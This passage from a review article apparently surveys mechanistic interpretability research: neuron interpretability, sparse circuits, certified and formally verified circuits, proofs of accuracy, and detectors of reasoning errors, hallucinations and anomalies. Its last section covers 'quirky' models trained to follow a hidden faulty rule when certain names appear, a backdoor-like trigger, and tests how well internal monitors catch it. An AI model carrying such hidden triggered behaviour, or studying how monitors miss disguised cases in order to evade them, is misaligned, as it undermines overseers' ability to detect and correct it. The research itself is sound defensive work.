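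On this view, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses developed from a single original one. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, changing the architecture without adding neurons should not have solved it.

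For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can have different roles.) News reports contrasted this with a 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata, that rated only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% figure came from GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures relied on different tools and different standards for "one meaning."

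Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that standard is too loose and says several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that understanding individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may have a different role in combination with others. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

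Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested whether another model could use it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text. The model did so with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy comparison, because a description can be much too broad and still rule out most random text. New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

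These results rebut the charge that the essay was only a hunch more effectively than they rebut Nanda's objection about combinations. In the football example, someone could predict the activity of h1 and h2 perfectly and still not realise that the model uses the pair to represent cheese. Tigges and colleagues trace how other parts of the model use each neuron, which could reveal such a case, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. If 10% of the neurons in a 200-neuron circuit had a second or unknown function, the labels on 20 nodes might be misleading. Using neurons removes the reconstruction error, but people still have to interpret them correctly.

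### Training a model to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by changing the model. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations, so training should favor keeping those computations separate.

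Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every node outside the circuit with its average activation. Each node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

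The simplest circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to predict the closing mark.

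Every step in this circuit corresponds to particular weights, with no dictionary or error nodes. But the main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others may matter on different text, and Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes also respond to things outside the task.

### Predicting a failure on long lists

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat, as in [1, 2], or with two if it is nested, as in 1, 2. The circuit has three steps:

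1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives equal attention to all the tokens so far and averages these marks. It writes the result to one number in the residual stream, which serves as the nesting depth.
3. A second head compares this number with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The second step is flawed because an average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. The invented figures below compare this mechanism, using a threshold of 0.15, to a model that keeps a true count and predicts two brackets if the count is at least 2.

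| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction from averaging | Prediction from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both errors that averaging predicts. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it predict only one closing bracket. The long-list error appeared in the unablated model and closely tracked the fall in the number that represents depth. Dense models of similar ability also made this error.

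The long-list result is better evidence than a high faithfulness score. Long lists can distinguish counting from averaging, which faithfulness can't do because it doesn't test the explanation of a circuit. The stray brackets don't distinguish them either, as the last row shows. Researchers also usually measure faithfulness on the kind of prompt they used to find the circuit, after a search that rewarded good performance on those prompts, whereas the long lists were a new kind of input. Because the complete model made the error, it could not have come from the choice of replacement activations or from a circuit that the mask had created.

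The circuit predicted which wrong answer the model would give, and the error followed the internal depth signal. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy on long lists alone, since small models may struggle with long inputs for many reasons. Gao and colleagues report the same error in the dense models, but no circuit. Those models may use the same mechanism, or have the same weakness for another reason.

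The case also shows what tracing connections can add to reading activations. A probe trained on short lists could have read the nesting depth accurately without indicating that long lists would cause problems. Testing the probe on long lists might have revealed the fading signal, but the circuit gave the researchers a reason to check long lists.

### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined only three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

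The other two circuits were harder to isolate than the quotation-mark circuit. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description above leaves out 59 further components with another 1,217 edges. Many concepts in the more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in the circuits would require a form of causal scrubbing, which they did not do.

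To explain existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. They could then change an interpretable activation in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense one. When they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single mark had in the first test.

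These results are preliminary, and bridges bring back the original problem. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. A circuit in the sparse model therefore explains the dense model only as far as the bridges translate accurately and both models compute their answers in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a narrow subject, such as refusal or deception, which would at least take less compute.

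## Can claims about circuits be proved?

The circuit tests described so far cover only a sample of the possible prompts and ablations. A proof would cover every case within a stated range. Researchers have tried to prove that small changes to a dataset won't change which circuit a search finds, that a given circuit matches the full model over a range of inputs, and that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value.

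### Certifying that a search is stable

A search can return different circuits for different samples of prompts, as Méloux and colleagues found for EAP-IG. Certified Circuits, the method that removed the bird neuron from the crocodile circuit, puts a limit on this. Anani and colleagues designed it to work with any discovery algorithm:

1. Make many random subsets of the dataset by deleting each example with probability p_del.
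2. Run the algorithm on each subset, and record how often it selects each part of the model.
3. Keep a part if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and reject it if the algorithm omits it in more than a share τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example:

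r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If τ and p_del are both 0.9, the fraction is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so r = 4.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose somebody edits four examples. A random subset omits all four with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and in those runs the edits make no difference. Even if the edits reversed the algorithm's choice in the other 34.4% of runs, a part that had received 90% of the votes would still keep 55.6%. Five edits could reduce its share to 49%, below a majority.

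Anani and colleagues prove only that no majority reverses within r edits, but they state that a certified circuit doesn't change at all. By the same arithmetic, four edits can lower a part's share from 90% to 55.6%, which is below the threshold. The method would then abstain on that part rather than reject it, but the circuit would still lose it.

The method did produce smaller circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, and the certified version needed 12.9%, with r = 9 for a dataset of 100 prompts. On the later-year task, the certified circuit had 1% of the edges instead of 4%, with r = 50. That radius required a deletion rate of 99%, which leaves an average of one prompt per run. The extra runs take relatively little computation, because the researchers can reuse most of the calculations. In an image classifier, 1,000 runs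 took only 2.4 times as long as one.

The results for image classifiers look better still, but they are harder to interpret. On ordinary photographs, certified circuits identified their own class 95% of the time using 34% of the model's components, while uncertified circuits did so 83% of the time using 70%. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, certified circuits scored 94%, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full model. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that assigned that class to every image would score 100%. A circuit that succeeds on images where the model nearly always fails may be a good classifier, but it doesn't reproduce what the model does. In the main image results, the certificates also guarantee stability against only one edit.

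Stability does not establish that a circuit is the model's mechanism. An algorithm that ignored the dataset and always returned the same ten edges would be perfectly stable. So would one that always chose h1 when either h1 or h2 could do the task. And if every crocodile photograph showed water, a neuron that detects water could be voted into the crocodile circuit every time.

### Verifying a circuit on every nearby input

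*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) checks the circuit itself using neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output for every input in a region. The basic technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 1 and 2, then 4 − 3x is between −2 and 1, and max(0, 4 − 3x) is between 0 and 1.

Calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. If x is between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x as separate ranges gives −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Modern verifiers track some of the relationships between terms and divide difficult regions into smaller ones, which gives tighter limits but takes longer.

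To compare a circuit with its model, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one network with a shared input and ask a verifier to limit the difference between their outputs. They offer two guarantees:

- **Over inputs:** if each input value changes by at most ε, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's. Everything outside the circuit is fixed at zero.
- **Over replacements:** on a given input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's whatever activations the removed parts receive, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those activations.

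The second guarantee partly answers the objection that faithfulness depends on an arbitrary choice of replacement, since it covers a whole range of choices.

The search removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that checks only three sample images. They then used the verifier to check how many of the circuits from the ordinary search satisfied the guarantee over inputs.

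| Network's task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit, average size | Ordinary circuits that passed | Verified circuit, average size | Time for a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
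| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed. The verified circuits all pass by construction and are only slightly larger.

However, each circuit's guarantee covers only three images of one class and a small region around them. In the digit network, each pixel value could change by 0.01, and the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the model's by up to 2. When Hadad and colleagues let pixels change by 0.05, the average verified circuit needed 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit may therefore have to include most of the model to match it over a wider region.

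Proofs about circuits in language models are a long way off. The largest network in the table has 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Text also lacks an obvious equivalent of a slightly altered image. A small region around a prompt's token vectors may contain no other real prompt, so a guarantee for that region might not cover a paraphrase.

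### Proving that a circuit is as small as possible

Removing parts until no single part can be removed without changing the output doesn't guarantee a minimal circuit. In the earlier network that computes h1 + h2 + h3, where h1 and h2 equal x and h3 equals −x, removing any one unit changes the output, but removing h2 and h3 together does not.

A test is *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that, with a monotonic test, removing parts one at a time finds a circuit with no smaller passing circuit inside it. The ordinary faithfulness test, with removed parts set to zero, is not monotonic in this network, because h1 alone gives x but adding h2 changes the output to 2x.

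They also prove that requiring both guarantees at once makes the test monotonic, under two conditions. The region for replacements must include the region for inputs, and the removed parts must be able to take their values from different inputs. The second condition matters here because h2 and h3 always cancel when they come from the same input, so h1 passes alone. If h2 = 4 comes from one input and h3 = −1 from another, the output is x + 3, and h1 fails. Only the complete network then passes a test that requires an exact match, which is consistent with all three units affecting the answer.

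A monotonic test also lets researchers prove a minimum circuit size. Suppose a circuit always fails without part a, and always fails if b and c are both missing. Every working circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two parts. Hadad and colleagues collected such constraints for the digit network, using sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the circuit they found was as small as the constraints allowed, which proves that no smaller one would pass.

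This result is stronger than those of the minimality tests in earlier sections, but several circuits can share the smallest size.

### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove something about its behaviour. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

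The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible for longer sequences or larger vocabularies. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that establish a lower bound on accuracy, such as 95%.

The first step was to work out how the models do the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

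Because attention takes a weighted average, the model's output scores for a sequence such as 10, 20, 50, 30 are closely related to its scores for simpler sequences that contain 50, end in 30 and include either 10 or 20 but not both. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all the relevant simpler sequences, it is right on the original, so their proof only has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four.

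They shortened the proof further by not checking every combination of three. Instead, they used the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, and assumed the worst case for the rest of the calculation.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
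| Avoid checking every combination of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its bound is 70.2%, which is 29.7 percentage points below the models' true accuracy of 99.9%.

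A proof differs from a faithfulness test mainly in how it treats the replacement values. Researchers choose these values in a faithfulness test, but a proof must allow for whichever values do the most harm, an approach Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. An incorrect explanation can therefore make the bound loose but never false. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that the simplified explanation described more accurately.

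The same assumption makes the method hard to scale. Suppose the explained part of a model gives the correct answer a lead of 3, and five unexplained parts can each raise or lower that lead by up to 1. These changes might normally cancel, but in the worst case the lead is −2 and the proof fails. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead.

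Two later papers extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that does clock-style addition, where 9 + 5 can equal 2. Earlier researchers had explained most of this network, but not how its MLP produces the required values. The paper explains the MLP as approximating an integral by a sum, and supports this with a formal proof.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to choose between competing explanations of networks that combine operations, such as two reorderings of a list. The paper turns the explanations into proofs and finds that its own explanation gives tighter bounds with less computation. This is useful when several explanations pass the usual tests, though a better proof doesn't rule out an explanation that nobody has proposed.

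### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

The proofs above start from a given circuit or explanation, or rely on a slow search to find one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) ask whether any algorithm could find the best circuit quickly. Their results are about MLPs, which are also components of transformers.

It can be hard to determine whether a network has a circuit of at most k parts that gives the same output as the whole network. For one input, a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but there are a huge number of circuits to try. For all inputs, even checking one circuit may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many questions of this kind are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.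 Some belong to a class that is probably harder still, and many remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

Many of these questions also remain hard when some feature of the network or circuit, such as its depth, is small. Suppose we want a circuit of 10 edges in a model with 32,491. A computer can easily run a method that takes 2¹⁰ × 32,491 steps, or about 33 million, but can't feasibly run one that takes 32,491¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that methods of the first kind don't exist for many of these questions.

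These conclusions depend on two unproved assumptions, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. The first means that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve, and the second is the corresponding assumption about problems where some feature is small. The conclusions do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time.

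P versus NP remains open. Even a problem that takes less than exponential time can be infeasible to solve in practice. For example, 2^(n/log₂n) grows more slowly than an exponential, but for n = 32,491 it is about 2²¹⁶⁷.

Even if both assumptions are true, they don't rule out useful heuristics, which are methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. A hardness result means that no fast algorithm succeeds on *every* network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may be easier. Similarly, Hadad and colleagues calculate a circuit's minimum size using existing software that often solves the problem quickly, even though it is also NP-hard in general.

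Researchers can also settle for a *quasi-minimal* circuit, one that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues show that such a circuit is easy to find. Their method puts the parts in order and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more part makes the circuit fail, which takes about 15 tests for 32,491 edges. But the circuit could still contain thousands of unnecessary edges.

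Researchers may find a good circuit with a heuristic such as EAP-IG without showing that it is the smallest. If the network is small enough, a verifier could then check whether the circuit matches the model, regardless of how they found it.

### Guarantees for probes

Probes can have comparable guarantees, and some are easier to obtain. The voting argument behind Certified Circuits applies to any procedure that turns a dataset into a yes-or-no answer. For example, many probes could be trained on random subsets of the training data and then vote on whether a prompt is harmful. With τ and p_del at 0.9, no set of four edits to the training data could reverse a 90% majority on that prompt.

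The effect of small changes to an activation is also easy to bound. The linear probe in the earlier example had weights (2, −1) and gave the activation (3, 1) a score of 4. Moving the activation by a distance d changes the score by at most d × √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24d, so the score stays positive unless the activation moves by at least 1.79. Checking whether a small change to the *input* could move it that far requires verifying the model up to the probe's layer, which has the same size limits as verifying a circuit.

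Ordinary statistics can put an upper bound on a probe's error rate too. If a probe makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on prompts from the same source is below 0.3%. This method works for models of any size, but the bound doesn't cover new kinds of prompt, such as the disguised attacks that Gemini's probes often missed.

Some questions about activations are easy even by Adolfi and colleagues' standards. For example, running the model on two lists of inputs is enough to find every neuron whose activation is above a threshold on one list and below it on the other.

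All these guarantees concern what someone can read from the activations. In the first two-unit network, it would be easy to prove that a probe on the idle unit h2 always reads x, but this would not help establish what the network does. To prove that the small transformers find the largest number, Gross and colleagues needed to know how the attention head turns its inputs into output scores, which a probe does not show.

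## Which method better detects errors and anomalies?

Researchers have to run the methods on the same task to learn which better detects errors and anomalies in a large network, because proofs about small networks do not settle this. A few have done so, some to detect mistakes and others to detect answers, right or wrong, that a model reached in an unusual way.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

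Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, made the most direct comparison. They tried to detect wrong steps in a chain of thought, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), treats each step separately:

1. Replace the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, one for each layer.
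2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of the step and prune it by influence.
3. Summarise the graph as a fixed list of numbers.
4. Use a trained classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

Some of the numbers the classifier uses are global statistics, such as the count of active features and the probability of the model's top next token. Others describe the nodes, including how strongly the features are active, how much they influence the output and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the path is from the prompt to the output. The classifier does not use the meanings of the features.

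Llama worked through Boolean expressions (combinations of "True" and "False"), arithmetic expressions, and word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. A larger Llama model labelled each step as right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps that a program labelled the same way. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later calculation can be correct but start from a wrong number.

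The table gives the AUROC for CRV and some of the methods they compared it with.

| Method | What it reads | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token's probability | Output | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy (one number that combines all the output scores) | Output | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| CoE-C | Changes in activations from layer to layer | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Linear probe | Average activation over the step | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
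| Probe with a hidden layer | Average activation over the step | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | Attribution graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

CRV did best on all three datasets. The next best method was always an output statistic, so the probes did worse than a simple check of the model's confidence.

Even with an AUROC of 0.925, CRV would be impractical for flagging errors when they are rare. Only 120 in 10,000 arithmetic steps (1.2%) were wrong. To catch 95% of those, or 114, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps, or about 3,660, so only 3% of its warnings would be real. The best of the other methods would raise about 6,260 false alarms to catch as many errors. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say that it needs orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read outputs or activations.

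A classifier trained on one kind of problem also tends to do badly on the others:

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best other method, from the first table | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

A score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Training on all three datasets mostly solves the problem, but that requires labelled errors from every kind of task the classifier will be used on.

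### Where does CRV's advantage come from?

The probes were weak partly because of the activations they used. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best layer for each probe, and for both the Boolean problems and GSM8K it was layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the model has done any computation. The average of those vectors shows which tokens the step contains, but not their order or the problem they belong to. A step such as "3 × 4 = 12" might be right for one word problem and wrong for another, but a layer-0 probe would give it the same score in both. On these two datasets, Zhao and colleagues were therefore comparing a graph of the model's computation with a record of which tokens appear in the step.

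Averaging is not the whole explanation, because a probe on the step's last token did slightly worse. The rarity of errors may also have hurt the linear probe, which had to learn 4,096 weights from Boolean training data with only about 200 wrong steps. CRV's classifier uses far fewer inputs.

CRV's advantage over the linear probe must come from the information in its graph statistics, or from how easy it is to learn from them, because the advantage remains when both methods use logistic regression. CRV normally uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 0.764 on Boolean problems, 0.895 on arithmetic and 0.738 on GSM8K.

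That information is not all about connections. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic:

| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| Without the connection statistics | 0.909 | 39.2% |
| Without the global statistics | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| Without the node statistics | 0.883 | 49.1% |

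Without the connection statistics, CRV kept 90% of its lead over energy. The global group includes the top token's probability and the output's entropy, which are output statistics. The node group includes the average and maximum activation of the features.

This doesn't prove that tracing is unimportant. The node group also contains each feature's influence on the output, which comes from tracing, and influence determined which nodes were kept. The groups may also overlap, in which case the remaining statistics could make up for a missing group. A run with only the connection statistics would have been more informative.

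CRV builds its graph at the end of a step, after the model has done the calculation. When the model writes "7 * 14 = 98", for example, it calculates 98 at the equals sign, but the graph traces what influences the token after 98. Some of CRV's success may therefore come from how the model processes a mistake already in the text. Moving the graph to the end of the *previous* step reduced AUROC from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and from 0.759 to 0.687 on Boolean problems, and made almost no difference on GSM8K. Some warning signs evidently exist before the model starts the step, but neither position captures the calculation itself.

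### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct errors. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and eventually answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually strong feature in a late layer. The researchers found a last-layer feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and multiplied the result by 7 to get the right answer, 147.

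In the second case, (-(5+(4*9))), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gives the correct answer of −41.

A probe's score alone would not have suggested which feature to change. But these are two selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such corrections fail or whether the same changes would make correct steps wrong. They describe the corrections as evidence that the error signatures are causally involved. The experiments show that multiplication features affect which operation the model chooses, but they did not change the graph's density or any other pattern of connections. In the first case, the clue was a high activation, which someone might also have found in a list of active transcoder features without tracing a circuit.

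### Stronger probes

Probes can do much better on arithmetic if they read the right token. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on three-digit additions such as "327+471=". They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer, both from the activation at the equals sign. This detector flagged an error when the two probes disagreed. Most of their detectors were over 90% accurate in later layers, on data where half the answers were wrong.

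A probe might succeed by doing the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues checked what probes could read earlier in the model. At layer 5, probes read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could not read the correct sum well until much later layers. If a probe could add the numbers itself, it should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

The detectors trained on plain additions were also about 85% accurate on addition-only GSM8K problems, with no further training. One detector flagged 200 steps, 178 of which were wrong. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11.8% of the errors and, with most wordings of the request, left every correct step unchanged.

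These results are not directly comparable with CRV's because Sun and colleagues used a different model, a fixed format for each calculation and only one operation, and errors were far more common. Their probes also look for a different kind of mistake. In the example that Zhao and colleagues corrected, "7 * 14 = 98" is true, and the model's mistake was multiplying at that point. A probe that compares the model's result with the correct product would have found no error. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that the scores of 0.54 for Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic probes are the limit of what activations can show.

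Research on hallucinations, in which a model states something false or unsupported, also suggests that the choice of probe matters. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that attention probes, like those tested on Gemini, beat linear probes by up to 0.231 in AUROC when predicting hallucinations before the model starts to answer.

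Probes can also beat output-based methods. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe's AUROC was at least 0.367 higher than that of the best sampling-based method, which relies on several sampled answers, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the sampling methods must have scored at most 0.633 in every combination, which makes them weak competitors. Even so, this ranking reverses the one in the CRV study.

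### Other signals from graphs

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) compared activations with a different kind of graph, whose nodes are tokens and whose edges show how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. The study used solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. A detector had to identify exactly that step in a wrong solution and flag nothing in a correct one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on the two kinds of solution.

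| Detector's original input | Score | Score with curvature added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-graph statistics, logistic regression | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Last token's activation, logistic regression | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Last token's activation, probe with a hidden layer | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| Activations of every token in the step (ReProbe) | 0.293 | 0.347 |

Curvature, which compares an attention link with the links on either side of it, helped ReProbe most. The small gain for the probe with a hidden layer was not statistically significant. With the same classifier, the graph statistics did far better than the activations, but most of that gap disappeared when the probe had a hidden layer. The activations also came only from the last layer, while the graph statistics came from every layer.

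An attention graph differs from a circuit because it shows where a head could draw information from, but not whether that information affects the answer. The graph statistics in the first row also use activations, so even that row doesn't measure connections alone. However, the method takes much less compute than CRV, and adding curvature increased the time for a forward pass by only 18%.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues came closer to repeating the CRV experiment. They built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B as it answered questions using retrieved documents, then trained a graph-based neural network to predict which answers were wrong. On balanced test sets, the network's accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than that of Llama's own judgments of its answers. The graphs of correct answers tended to have longer paths and more evenly spread influence.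 *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found average differences between the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. These results suggest that graphs contain information about errors. But Guo and colleagues did not compare their detector with a probe, so we can't tell from their study whether the graphs provide any information beyond what a probe could get from the activations.

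### Anomalies in quirky models

All the detectors above except the output statistics and CoE-C learned from labelled mistakes. Anomaly detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, need only examples of normal operation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this approach on models they had trained to answer in two ways. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and followed a faulty rule when the name was from a "Bob-like" group. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule was to add one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36.

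The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so detectors could do well by recognising "Alice". Adding more names made most of the tasks harder.

Johnston and colleagues compared three internal signals: activations, attributions and SAE features. The attribution signal estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced with its average, using the same gradient shortcut as EAP. The SAE signal records which learned features are active. The team scored how unusual each case was with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

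| Signal | Score | Mistral 7B, mean AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| SAE features | Simplified Mahalanobis | not reported | 0.729 |
| SAE features | Number of features never seen in training | not reported | 0.737 |

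Attribution was about level with activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. SAE features were slightly worse than the activations they came from.

Differences between tasks were much larger. Averaged over detectors, AUROC on Llama was 0.971 for squaring numbers and 0.932 for addition, but 0.528 for judging sentiment and 0.494 for questions about city populations. On Mistral, AUROC for the population questions was 0.909. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. This may be partly because Llama often learned the quirks less strongly, though it clearly learned the sentiment one.

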